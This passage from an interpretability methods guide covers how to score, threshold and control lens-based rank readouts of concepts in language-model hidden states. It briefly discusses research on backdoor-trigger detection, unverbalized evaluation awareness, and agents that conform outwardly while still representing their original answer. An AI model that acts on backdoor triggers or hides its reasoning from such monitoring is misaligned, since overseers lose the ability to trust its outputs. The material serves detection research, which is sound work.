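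Wendler and colleagues found that most of a middle-layer hidden state in Llama-2 lay in directions that barely affect any token's score. They suggest that the model represents concepts in a form that belongs to no language but lies closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones. They do not conclude that the model first translates the text into English.

English may not dominate in this way in a model trained on a different mix of text. For a Korean passage in Qwen3.6-27B, Mazaheri found one concept at the top of the layer 42 readout, in five forms and two scripts. "Korean" came first, followed directly by the Chinese words for the Korean language and for South Korea. A target set for this model should probably include Chinese words.

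One way to find the relevant forms is to read a few prompts where the concept certainly matters, note which forms appear, and then measure on different prompts. Adding forms after seeing the test results would make almost any concept look prominent.

### Best rank or average rank

Suppose a lens ranks four forms of one concept, with "aquarium" 3rd, "aquariums" 40th, "Aquarium" 900th and the Spanish "acuario" 30,000th. The best rank is 3. The average rank is 7,736, and nearly all of that comes from the Spanish word. Averaging the logarithms of the ranks and converting back gives 239.

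The best rank fits the claim that a concept is prominent, since one high-ranking form is enough to establish it. The forms also can't share a rank, so if "Korean" ranks first, the Chinese word for it can rank second at best. With an average, each low-ranking form lowers the concept's score, so a more complete list of translations makes the concept look weaker.

The best rank has the opposite bias, because every added token is another chance to rank high. If the ranking were random, the expected best rank of $m$ tokens in a vocabulary of $V$ would be

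$$\frac{V+1}{m+1}$$

If tokens were ranked at random in a vocabulary of 248,320, the expected best rank would be about 124,000 for one token, 41,000 for five and 12,000 for twenty. A concept with twenty forms therefore has an advantage over a concept with one. Giving the comparison concept the same number of forms approximately removes this advantage. *Silent Dissent* takes the best rank among the words of a name and does the same for the comparison name.

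Another option is to add up the probabilities of all the forms, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* does. Several forms can then contribute, though one high-probability token usually makes up most of the sum.

### Ranking whole phrases

Some concepts have no single token in any form. *Silent Dissent* represents each word of a name by its first token, which works if few other likely words begin the same way. But "black" is the first token of both "black hole" and "black coffee". In an example from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Llama-3.1-8B is given a description of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The J-lens ranks "black" 8th at layer 24, but the rank doesn't show which phrase it belongs to. Averaging the directions of "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, since "hole black" would get the same average. Single words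 have this problem too. One-word concepts make up 37% of that paper's test set, and all of them, including "blackmail", take several tokens.

To handle phrases, Gurnee and colleagues' Template Lens uses a fixed list of concepts with a precomputed direction for each, so it can't find anything that isn't on the list. A version with 38,400 concepts contained only 25.7% of the phrases in the test set.

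*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* introduces Concept Lens, which builds a separate list of candidates for each hidden state. It takes tokens from different parts of the J-lens ranking and treats each as the possible start of a phrase. The model then receives the original text and completes each phrase, so "black" may become "black hole".

To score a candidate $C$, the method needs a direction for it. It puts the candidate into a fixed prompt that asks the model to keep the concept in mind and then continues with an unrelated sentence about the capital of France. The hidden states on that sentence still carry traces of the concept. The method subtracts the usual hidden state $\mu_t$ at each position $t$ and takes a weighted average:

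$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big)$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1 and come from a calibration on 300 single-token words. If the direction comes from a different layer than the one under study, the method looks for a vector at the new layer with nearly the same effect through the J-lens. It then scores phrases and ordinary tokens $w$ against the same hidden state:

$$\text{score}(C) = m\,\langle \text{unit}(\text{norm}(J_\ell v_C)),\ \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\rangle$$

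$$\text{score}(w) = m\,\langle \text{unit}(u_w),\ \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\rangle$$

Here "unit" scales a vector to length 1, and $m$ is a constant that doesn't affect the order. This gives one ranking of "black hole" and every vocabulary token. The ordinary J-lens doesn't scale the token rows $u_w$ to length 1, so it favours tokens with long rows. A rank of 10 under Concept Lens therefore isn't quite the same as a rank of 10 under the J-lens.

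The researchers checked the directions on 500 words that are single tokens and therefore have a J-lens direction of their own. They split each word in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port", and computed a direction from the pieces. This direction was closer to the original word's than to any of the other 499 in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases. When they instead used the direction of the first piece, or the average of both pieces, this was true in at most 66.8% of cases.

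The main test used 2,400 prompts and five models. Each prompt describes a concept without naming it and asks for one of its properties. Rank@10 is the percentage of prompts for which the concept reaches the top ten in at least one of the model's workspace layers. The last two columns are for Concept Lens with the J-lens.

| Model | Rank@10, Concept Lens with J-lens | Rank@10, Concept Lens with R-lens | Rank@10, Template Lens | Concept among the candidates | Rank@10 if the researchers add the concept |
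|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 61.9 | 19.9 | 49.2 | 91.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 52.6 | 22.2 | 40.4 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 41.6 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 40.3 | 21.9 | 30.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 | 56.4 | 83.3 |
| Average | 36.6 | 54.5 | 21.7 | 43.5 | 89.0 |

Concept Lens is limited mainly by its list of candidates. With the J-lens, the right phrase is on the list for fewer than half of the prompts on average. When the researchers add it by hand, it reaches the top ten in 80 to 99% of cases. Concept Lens therefore usually fails because the right phrase was not on the list, so a failure is poor evidence that the phrase is absent from the hidden state.

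The models can guess a lot from the text alone. Given the prompt and the correct first token, they completed the phrase correctly 89.9% of the time. To test whether the ranking depends on the hidden state as well as the prompt, the researchers kept the candidates and their directions fixed and replaced the hidden state with one from a similar prompt about another concept. The share of concepts in the top ten fell from 71.1% to 0.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 64.9% to 10.1% in Qwen3-14B. The score therefore depends on the hidden state, at least for pairs in which both concepts were already on the candidate list.

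It is less clear whether the lens helps find candidates. In four of the models, first tokens from the R-lens led to better lists than the prompt alone. But in Qwen3.6-27B, the list included the right phrase in 61.7% of cases with the prompt alone and 43.0% with the R-lens tokens.

The wording of the prompt also strongly affects the results. When the researchers rephrased 1,518 of the prompts and asked for only the answer, Concept Lens with the J-lens found between 0.3% and 4.2% of the concepts in Qwen3-14B, depending on the phrasing. The paper suggests that the model may not consistently form the intermediate concept under these prompts. No one knows for certain which concepts a model represents while it answers, so Rank@10 measures agreement with the concepts the researchers expected.

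Concept Lens is quick to set up if a J-lens already exists. Calibrating it for Qwen3.6-27B took 0.1 hours on an A100 GPU, while building the Template Lens took 20 to 30 hours and $1,500 to $2,000 in API fees.

### Which positions to read

The target has a rank at every layer and every position of the prompt. If the prompt contains the concept's name, the name ranks first or nearly first at its own position, as Mazaheri notes, which makes that position useless for measuring anything else. Many studies therefore take the rank at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. At that position, the target competes with words the model is about to output.

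This may be why the first experiment in *Silent Dissent* failed. The study tests whether an AI agent that gives in to a majority still represents what led to its original answer. At first, the researchers looked for the original answer, a multiple-choice letter, at the position where the agent states its new one. As a check, they had a coordinator tell the agent which letter to report, regardless of its own answer. The agent's own letter should have shown up in the readout, but it ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases, so the measurement could not detect a difference the researchers knew was there.

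The researchers kept the same token position but changed the target. In the main experiment, the agent completes statements such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", and the target is the intermediate step, Spain, which nobody mentions. After the agent answers correctly, three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The researchers then look for "Spain" at the last token before the agent answers again. Their score is the share of readouts in which "Spain" is among the top 100 tokens, minus the share for a control country unrelated to the conversation.

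In other tasks the concept may appear at any token. For example, a model may represent citrus fruits in its hidden states while it copies a sentence. An average over all the copied tokens then measures how persistent the concept is, and the best rank measures whether it appeared at all. A longer sentence gives the concept more chances to rank highly, so best ranks are only comparable between texts of similar length.

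### Which layers to read

Three studies of Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, used quite different ranges of layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* used layers 8 to 59, Mazaheri used 24 to 59, and *Silent Dissent* used 52 to 55.

The last of these ranges is narrow because the researchers kept only layers where, on a separate set of development questions, the J-lens score was at least 0.3 and exceeded the logit lens score by at least 0.25. An earlier rule, which required only a high J-lens score, had selected layer 62 alone. The choice of layers affected both the score and the comparison between lenses. On the test questions, agents that gave in had J-lens scores of 0.22 in layers 52 to 55 and 0.73 at layer 62. The logit lens scored 0.00 in layers 52 to 55, but at layer 62 there was no clear difference between the lenses. The researchers registered the range before they collected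 any test data for this model, so they could not have picked it to suit the test results.

Studies also combine layers in different ways. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* takes the best rank across the range of layers, while Mazaheri and *Silent Dissent* compute a score at each layer and average the scores. If a concept ranks 1st at 4 of 36 layers and 50,000th at the other 32, its best rank is 1, but averaging the logarithms of its ranks and converting back gives about 15,000. Taking the best rank therefore detects a concept that surfaces at any layer, while averaging measures how prominent it is throughout the range.

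Chance has little effect on the best rank over many layers. If the rankings were shuffled randomly, a phrase on the candidate list of Concept Lens would reach the top ten in at least one layer of the range at most 0.33% of the time. A more likely problem is that one layer with an odd readout decides the result. The weakness of the average is instead that it depends on where the range begins and ends. Starting at layer 8 instead of 24 adds 16 early layers, where the J-lens may not yet read the concept well.

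### Five ways to score a rank

Let $s_v$ be the lens score of token $v$, and $s_z$ that of the target token $z$. The raw rank is one more than the number of tokens that score higher:

$$r = 1 + \big|\{v : s_v > s_z\}\big|$$

Tokens with the same score as the target don't worsen its rank. A stricter convention gives the target the worst rank among the tied tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* uses the stricter convention when comparing scoring rules, because some rules give the same score to all phrases that share a first token.

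The other scores are functions of $r$ and, for percentile rank, of the vocabulary size $V$.

| Score | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank | $1 - \dfrac{r-1}{V-1}$ | 0 to 1 |
| Log-rank | $-\log_{10} r$ | $-\log_{10} V$ to 0 |
| Reciprocal rank | $1/r$ | $1/V$ to 1 |
| Top-$k$ hit rate | Share of readouts with $r \le k$ | 0 to 1 |

In all of them, a higher value means a more prominent concept. For the 248,320 tokens of Qwen3.6-27B, they give the following values, with the last column showing whether a single readout counts as a hit:

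| Raw rank | Percentile rank | Log-rank | Reciprocal rank | In the top 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 25 | 0.9999 | −1.40 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.9996 | −2.00 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.9960 | −3.00 | 0.001 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.9597 | −4.00 | 0.0001 | No |
| 100,000 | 0.5973 | −5.00 | 0.00001 | No |

A person who reads the top ten tokens would see the concept at rank 1 but miss it at rank 25. These two ranks differ by only 0.0001 in percentile rank, but by 1.40 in log-rank. Percentile rank is the more sensitive score at the other end of the table. It falls by 0.36 between ranks 10,000 and 100,000, while log-rank falls by 1, the same as between ranks 1 and 10. Reciprocal rank is close to zero for every token outside the top few dozen.

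The scores can also disagree about which lens is better on average. Suppose one lens ranks a concept 1st on one prompt and 1,000th on another, while a second lens ranks it 3rd on both. The average reciprocal rank is higher for the first lens (0.50 against 0.33). The average log-rank score is higher for the second (−0.48 against −1.50), and so is the top-10 hit rate (100% against 50%). Raw ranks are the worst choice for averaging, because a single prompt with a rank of 100,000 outweighs a hundred prompts with ranks in the hundreds.

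Percentile rank is the only one of these scores that takes vocabulary size into account. Rank 100 corresponds to a percentile rank of 0.9969 in Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 and 0.9996 in a vocabulary of 248,320. In the larger vocabulary, 0.9969 would correspond to rank 769. Mazaheri therefore chose percentile rank as the main score, but also recorded log-rank because even large changes in rank hardly affect percentile rank near the top of the ranking.

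### How saturation moves a peak

One of Mazaheri's examples gives Qwen3.6-27B the Korean passage and asks either which language it is in or whether it contains a question mark. The table shows how many tokens score above "Korean" for each prompt, and the gaps between the two prompts follow from these counts.

| Layer | Tokens above "Korean" when asked for the language | Tokens above "Korean" when asked about a question mark | Gap in percentile rank | Gap in log-rank |
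|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 54 | 21,462 | 0.0862 | 2.59 |
| 42 | 5 | 6,349 | 0.0255 | 3.02 |
| 45 | 1 | 1,155 | 0.0046 | 2.76 |

From layer 39 to layer 45, the effect of the question almost disappears in percentile rank but stays roughly constant in log-rank. The gap in percentile rank shrinks because "Korean" also rises under the question-mark prompt, from 0.91 to 0.9953, while under the other prompt it is already near the maximum. This high percentile rank does not show that Korean is strongly represented, because at layer 45 more than a thousand tokens still score higher under the question-mark prompt, and the top ones are words for "sentence".

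The same thing happened across 200 passages. Mazaheri compared prompts that require the passage's language with prompts that don't. In the 64-layer network, the difference was largest at layer 26 in percentile rank and at layer 41 in log-rank. The two curves over depth had a correlation of only 0.581. At layers 40 to 44, 92% of the percentile ranks for the prompts that required the language were above 0.999, which left hardly any room for a difference in percentile rank where the difference in log-rank was largest. The log-rank difference was 3.50 at its peak, a factor of more than 3,000 in rank, and 1.22 at layer 26, a factor of about 17.

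Another experiment copied hidden states from one prompt into another and measured how far the readout shifted towards the language of the copied state. Measured in log-rank, the effect of copying at layer 39 was 25 to 38 times the largest effect at any layer below 36. In percentile rank, the ratio was between 1.1 and 2.7 and the data were compatible with no difference, so Mazaheri could not have located the layers that matter using percentile rank alone.

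Log-rank also assumes how much each change in rank should count. Moving from rank 2 to rank 1 raises it by 0.30, as much as moving from rank 200,000 to rank 100,000. In the Korean example, the only token ranked above "Korean" at layer 45 was a formatting marker that ends a message, so the log-rank was −0.30 instead of 0 even though no competing concept ranked higher.

### How a threshold changes a result

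A hit rate is easy to explain, but it depends on $k$. *Silent Dissent* originally planned to use the top 10, but no layer was usable at that threshold on the development questions for its first model, so it switched to the top 100 before running any test. It later recomputed the main result with other thresholds. The table shows how much more often the original intermediate step ("Spain" in the example) was among the top tokens than the control, in agents that had given in to the majority.

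| Model | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Only one of the four models appears to retain the concept when the cutoff is the top 10 tokens. Three do at the top 100, and the value for Llama is negligible. All four do at the top 500. In most of these models, then, the concept typically ranked between 100 and 500, far above an average token but too low to show up at the top of a readout.

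The value for Qwen3.5-4B falls from 0.85 to 0.70 even though a looser threshold can only add hits, so the control must have gained more hits than the target. The control's top-500 hit rate must be at least 0.15. With a very loose threshold, the control passes as well as the target, and the score separates them less clearly.

The threshold also affects whether giving in seems to weaken the concept. In Qwen3.6-27B, agents that gave in scored 0.45 times as high as agents whose peers had agreed with them when the threshold was the top 100, but 1.09 times as high when it was the top 500. Both ratios are uncertain because the two groups answered different sets of questions and the ratios have no error intervals.

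The comparison between lenses is just as sensitive to the cutoff. In Gemma, the J-lens scored 0.19 higher than the logit lens with the top 100, but only 0.07 higher with the top 500. *Silent Dissent* also compared the ranks directly, without a cutoff. Under the J-lens, the original concept ranked above the control in all four models, by 1.40, 0.48, 0.85 and 0.54 in log-rank, in the order of the table. Even in Llama, whose top-100 score was almost zero, the concept's rank was typically about 3.5 times better than the control's. But on this measure, the J-lens had no advantage over the logit lens in Qwen3.6-27B and did slightly worse in Gemma. In those two models, the logit lens also ranked the concept above the control, but mostly outside the top 100.

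The direct comparison of ranks supports the main claim, that agents that give in still represent the original concept, in all four models. It supports the claim that the J-lens reads that concept better in two of them, so the main claim is more robust.

### Matching the score to the question

Log-rank is the best default for finding the layer where a concept is most prominent, or for comparing two prompts when the concept already ranks high in both. It uses the whole ranking and still distinguishes rank 1 from rank 25.

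Percentile rank is better suited to weak signals. If an instruction moves a concept from rank 200,000 to rank 100,000, percentile rank rises by 0.40 and log-rank by 0.30 out of a possible 5.4, while the usual hit rates stay at zero. A high percentile rank is informative only alongside the raw rank.

A top-$k$ hit rate fits questions about what someone inspecting the readout would find. For these questions, $k$ should be the number of tokens the person or program checks, which is more often 10 than 500. If no such number exists, the result should hold at several values of $k$. Reciprocal rank is useful when only the first few tokens matter, for example if a monitoring program records just the top token at each layer.

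All of these scores ignore the size of the gap between tokens. A target can rank second whether its probability is just below the top token's or far below it. Mazaheri therefore adds a score based on the target's log-probability margin over control tokens of similar frequency, and reports the copying experiments under all three scores. A finding that appears under only one score may be an artifact of that score. Publishing the raw ranks would let others check whether a finding holds across the rank-based scores, since percentile rank, log-rank, reciprocal rank and hit rates can all be computed from the raw ranks and the vocabulary size.

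## Checking that a high rank is not an artefact

A target token can rank high in a readout for reasons unrelated to the concept it stands for. The lens may rank the token high whatever the text is about, the prompt may contain it, or the model may be about to output it. A search over many layers and positions can also produce a high rank by chance. Most checks for these problems need only a few more prompts or some control tokens.

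### Common tokens and a test on GPT-2

A model has to predict common tokens often, so it learns to give them high scores by default. In GPT-2, part of this preference comes from the final step, which adds a different constant to each token's score regardless of the hidden state. The logit lens and the J-lens both reuse that step, so their scores include the same constants.

In a 2026 forum post, a self-described beginner compared the two lenses on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The author wrote a new implementation of the J-lens and checked that it gave exactly the logit lens's scores when the identity matrix replaced the Jacobian. The author also compared its derivatives with the effect of small changes in the real network, and they matched to within about one part in a million.

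The main test measured how high each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict, over 60 prompts that the author had not used for fitting. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43. After the author refitted the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30, its median rank was between 405 and 12,717 at the first nine layers, mostly improving with depth, and reached single digits only at the last layer. A second test scored each lens's predictions of the next five tokens of the text from layer 9. The J-lens trailed by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, so it gave these tokens a probability several thousand times lower.

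The author then found a correlation of 0.656 between the constant and the logarithm of token frequency. At the first layer, subtracting the constant worsened the median rank of the correct token from 43 to 910 under the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the J-lens. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a random ranking would give a median of about 25,000. The J-lens's original rank of 2,759 therefore came from the constant, not from information it extracted from the hidden state. After the subtraction, the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers.

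The author tested a sparse J-lens, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in each Jacobian and setting the rest to zero. It beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, which seemed to reverse the result, but its top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts. The next token in ordinary text is often a comma or another common token, so a lens can score well on this test by giving nearly the same answer every time. Counting the distinct top tokens is a quick way to detect this.

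The test is good evidence that frequency can distort ranks, but weaker evidence against the J-lens. The J-lens isn't designed to predict the next token, and it was mostly worse at this than the logit lens in Sonnet 4.5 too. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The test on the next five tokens is stronger evidence because the J-lens averages over later positions, but that test still scores words in the text, not unspoken concepts.

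The small number of sequences may matter less than it seems, since 10 prompts were nearly enough in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, although those used a much larger model. The choice of positions mattered more. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence during fitting improved the J-lens's median rank, averaged over the early layers, from 8,320 to 408, but it still lost at every layer. In GPT-2 medium, it lost at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other, with median ranks of 221 and 220.

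### Controls of the same frequency

Subtracting a constant doesn't correct for the preference for common tokens in every model. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) notes that newer models often omit or reduce the added constant, and locates this preference in a direction tied to the unembedding matrix. How much a common token gains then depends on how far the hidden state extends along that direction.

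The length of a token's row in the unembedding matrix also affects its rank. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) plotted row length against token frequency for OLMo-1B early in training. Row length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in the sample, then decreased for the most common tokens. A longer row makes a token's score vary more between hidden states, so the token reaches the top of the ranking more often. Suppose two tokens' scores follow bell curves around zero, and one token's row is 25% longer. If the token with the shorter row exceeds a certain score once in about 32,000 readouts, the other exceeds it once in about 1,500. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda suggests that this could partly explain why English tokens tend to outrank their translations.

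A better remedy is to compare the target with control tokens of similar frequency. If $z$ is the target, $C$ the set of controls, $p$ the lens's probability and $s$ its score before softmax, the frequency-matched margin is

$$M(z) = \log p(z) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\log p(c) = s_z - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s_c$$

A word's margin over equally common words is the same in scores and in log-probabilities, because softmax subtracts the same number from every token's score when it converts scores to log-probabilities. In an invented readout, "water" ranks 50th with a score of 12, and equally common words average 11.8, so its margin is 0.2. "Aquarium" ranks 400th with a score of 10, but equally rare words average 4, so its margin is 6. The readout is therefore much better evidence for "aquarium" than for "water", although "water" ranks higher.

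Mazaheri used such a margin alongside the rank-based scores. The language of a passage stood out more when the model needed it to answer than when the question was about a question mark, by 0.089 in percentile rank and 2.79 in the margin. A third prompt told the model to treat the passage as if it were in some other language. Compared with the prompt about the question mark, the real language's percentile rank was 0.039 higher, but its margin was 1.26 lower. The real language therefore became weaker relative to equally common tokens, although the rank alone would suggest that any question about languages brings it out. The two scores also treat tokens near the top differently, so frequency may not be the only reason they disagree.

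The controls should resemble the target in more than frequency. *Learning to Read Out* matched tokens on six properties when it tested whether unembedding rows contain information about word categories:

- the logarithm of the token's count in a separate body of text
- its length in characters
- the length of its unembedding row, after subtracting the average row
- whether it starts with a space
- whether it is a special token, such as an end-of-text marker
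- its general type, for instance lowercase word, digit or punctuation

If no token matched on all six, the procedure relaxed the match.

The Zipf scale is convenient for measuring frequency alone. Each point is a tenfold difference, and a word at 3 occurs about once per million words. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a set of grammar tests that controls for word frequency, checks each form of a word separately, since "walks" and "walking" may differ in frequency. Each form in a target set needs a separate check too.

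Frequency matching doesn't remove every token-specific bias. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used lenses to look for words that name a hidden behaviour in a fine-tuned model. Within single layers, the J-lens usually ranked the right word higher than the logit lens did. It rarely had an advantage when the researchers combined layers, because the J-lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many of them. To find such tokens, a researcher can run the lens on a few dozen unrelated texts and list the tokens that keep ranking near the top. Which tokens rank high may also depend on the text used to fit the lens, as *Sparse Readout Prism* found for token readings in general. To test for this, a researcher can fit a second lens on different text and check whether the concept still ranks high.

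### A few very large dimensions

In many models, a few entries of the hidden state, called massive activations, are far larger than the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured entries of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40 and occurred in the final layers. In models with very large entries in the middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance between hidden states in those layers, while in other models it took hundreds of directions to account for that much.

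Massive activations typically appear in early layers, and residual connections carry them through the rest of the network (*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, 2026). They also seem hard to prevent by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer, but the models developed the same kind of outlier inside that channel, in a fixed dimension at the first token.

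Cosine similarity is affected most, because it depends on the length of the whole vector. Suppose hidden states have three entries, where the first is massive and the second represents aquariums. The concept vector is (5, 10, 0), where the 5 is left over from an imperfect subtraction. The hidden state is (1000, 8, 6) when the model is told to think about aquariums and (1000, 0, 10) when it is told not to. The average hidden state over prompts that mention no concept is (1000, 0, 0).

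| | "Think" | "Don't think" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, raw | 0.454 | 0.447 | 0.007 |
| Cosine similarity after subtracting the average | 0.716 | 0 | 0.716 |

The raw values are both high and almost equal because they mostly reflect the 5 and the 1000. Subtracting the average hidden state before computing the similarity (mean-centring) removes what all prompts share and leaves the difference between the instructions.

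A replication of Lindsey's copying experiment on 14 open models needed this correction for Gemma 3, where the uncorrected results were very noisy. The replicators saw no such problem with Qwen3 or Tulu 3. They estimated the average from 50 prompts that asked the model only to copy a sentence. These prompts contained no concept word, so the correction could not remove or add information about the concept. Subtracting an average over the "think" prompts would have removed part of the signal.

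Mean-centring removes only what stays constant. If the first entry in the example were 1,050 under "don't think" instead of 1,000, subtracting the average would leave 50 there, and the cosine similarity would be 0.44 even though nothing in the hidden state represents aquariums. Setting the massive entry to zero in both vectors before comparing them avoids this. The cosine similarity is then 0.8 for "think" and 0 for "don't think", however large that entry was.

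Massive entries also distort ranks. A massive entry adds nearly the same amount to a given token's score for every text, so the same tokens keep appearing at the top. In the GPT-2 test, the weights that remained in the sparse J-lens mostly belonged to two of the model's three known outlier dimensions, which probably explains the nine filler tokens. The first positions of a text are the worst affected, so the J-lens's reference implementation skips the first 16 during fitting. Measurements at those positions are best left out too.

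### Words that the prompt contains

If only one of the two prompts contains the target word, a difference in rank may only reflect attention copying the word forward. Prompts can easily differ in this way when one task needs extra information. In Mazaheri's experiment, the model sometimes has to report a letter that stands for the passage's language, so it needs a table with entries such as "Japanese → K". The comparison task asks whether the passage contains a question mark. It doesn't need the table, so a natural design would leave the table out of that prompt.

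Mazaheri put the table into every prompt and used a program to verify that either all the prompts for a passage named the language or none did. Mazaheri also ran the unbalanced version to see how much this mattered. The difference in percentile rank rose by about 26%, from 0.089 to 0.113. Accuracy had been 94% on both tasks but became 100% on one and 87.5% on the other, so the tasks now differed in difficulty as well. Most of the effect was real in this case, but in a study with no real effect, an extra 0.024 could look like a small positive finding.

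Mazaheri always named a wrong language in the prompt that told the model to treat the passage as being in another language. Naming the correct language would have put that language at about rank 1 just because the model copied it from the prompt.

Because the table names the correct language in every balanced prompt, that language's rank is too high in all of them, and only the differences between prompts are informative. To measure how prominent a concept is when nothing has mentioned it, a researcher has to keep the word, its other forms and its translations out of every prompt.

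Training data can cause the same confusion when researchers compare two models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* examined models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt activates. One of its methods ranks tokens by how strongly fine-tuning taught the model to respond to them. In some settings the trigger ranked first or second, but it ranked just as high in control models trained on the same prompts, trigger included, with normal answers. The high rank was therefore evidence that the trigger had occurred in the training data, not that it activated a backdoor. Another apparent detection, based on words of refusal, failed the same check.

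### Searching many layers and positions

A researcher who looks for a concept anywhere in a readout gives chance many opportunities. Take a search over 25 layers and 15 token positions, which makes 375 cells. The concept has five token forms, the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, and a hit means that any form is in the top ten of any cell. If every ranking were random, one form would be in the top ten of one cell with probability 10/150,000. With five forms, this is about 50/150,000, or 1 in 3,000. The chance of at least one hit in 375 independent cells is

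$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{3000}\right)^{375} \approx 0.12$$

So about 12% of trials would find a concept that isn't there. For $N$ cells, $m$ forms and a cutoff of $k$ in a vocabulary of $V$, the approximate chance is $1 - (1 - mk/V)^N$, which grows quickly with the size of the search:

| Cells | Forms | Cutoff | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Top 10 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 5 | Top 10 | 0.5% |
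| 375 | 5 | Top 1 | 1.2% |
| 375 | 5 | Top 10 | 12% |
| 375 | 5 | Top 100 | 71% |
| 6,000 | 5 | Top 10 | 86% |

The second row corresponds to fixing one layer in advance. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, always reads at two-thirds of the model's depth, for example at layer 42 of 64. If no layer is an obvious choice, a researcher can use a few prompts to pick one and then test on different prompts.

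The 12% is useful as a warning, but it could be far too high or far too low. Real ranks are not uniform. If one of the five forms is a common token whose rank is spread evenly over the top 1,000, it lands in the top ten of a given cell 1% of the time, and the chance of at least one hit in 375 independent cells is about 98%. The cells are not independent either, because neighbouring layers and positions share much of their content. If the readout were identical within blocks of 15 cells, there would be only 25 separate chances, and the 12% would fall to 0.8%. The ranks of a concept's forms also tend to rise and fall together.

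No formula takes all of this into account, so the baseline has to be measured. The researcher repeats the search on the same hidden states with control concepts that have the same number of forms, of similar frequency. If 20% of the controls reach the top ten somewhere, the chance rate for that search is 20%. The controls should be unrelated to both the target and the text, since a concept that fits the text may rank high for reasons other than chance.

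Each control concept must also go through the whole search, so that the target's best rank is compared with each control's own best rank. Checking the controls only in the cell where the target ranks best favours the target, because the researcher chose that cell for the target's rank. Selection alone can improve a result. In Mazaheri's results, a probe trained on shuffled labels for 20 languages reached 9% accuracy when the procedure also selected the best layer, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

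To turn such a comparison into a probability, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses the formula

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

where $R$ is the number of control runs and $b$ the number that did at least as well as the real one. That study's control runs use shuffled labels and random directions, but the formula works for control concepts too. If 4 of 99 unrelated concepts match or beat the target's best rank, then $p = 0.05$. Adding 1 to both numbers prevents a probability of zero, which no finite set of controls could justify. It also sets a minimum number of controls. With 20, as in *Learning to Read Out*, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, even if the target beats every one of them.

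### Words the model is about to output

The last layers prepare the next token, so a high rank there may only mean that the model is about to output the word. The J-lens can pick up upcoming words in earlier layers too. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) divides J-lens readings into predictions of tokens coming up soon and predictions of concepts. A single rank doesn't distinguish the two.

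If a concept's rank keeps improving up to the final layer and the model's output gives the word a high probability, the readout adds little to what the output already shows. A concept that peaks in the workspace layers and then drops out of the ranking is a better candidate for something the model represents without being about to say it. Averaging over the last layers is also risky because a concept that was prominent earlier may rank poorly there. In Qwen3.6-27B, Mazaheri found that the readouts above layer 48 returned to formatting tokens whatever the task was.

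The most reliable remedy is a task that requires the concept but has something else as its answer. Mazaheri used the table of letters for this purpose, so that the model would answer "K" instead of "Japanese". The language still stood out almost as much as when the model had to name it, by 0.089 against 0.099 in percentile rank. The frequency-matched margin, which doesn't flatten differences near the top, was 2.79 against 3.52. So most of the effect, at least in this model, doesn't depend on the language being the next word.

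A smaller model may fail at such a task. Qwen3.5-9B chose the right letter only 42% of the time, but answered the question about the question mark correctly 98.5% of the time. Mazaheri discarded the comparison because a difference in rank between the two prompts could reflect their difference in difficulty. That left only the prompt that asks for the language directly. With that prompt, the language's percentile rank rose by 0.293, but an unknown part of the increase comes from the model preparing to output the word.

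## Measuring selectivity across instructions and across concepts

A rank describes one hidden state under one prompt, so it can't show whether the instruction put the concept there or whether other concepts are just as strong. Those questions require comparisons across instructions and across concepts, respectively.

### Two kinds of difference

Let $S(c \mid p)$ be the strength of concept $c$ under prompt $p$, averaged over the tokens of interest. $S$ can be log-rank, cosine similarity or any other score where higher means stronger. The instruction gap is

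$$G(c) = S(c \mid \text{think about } c) - S(c \mid \text{don't think about } c)$$

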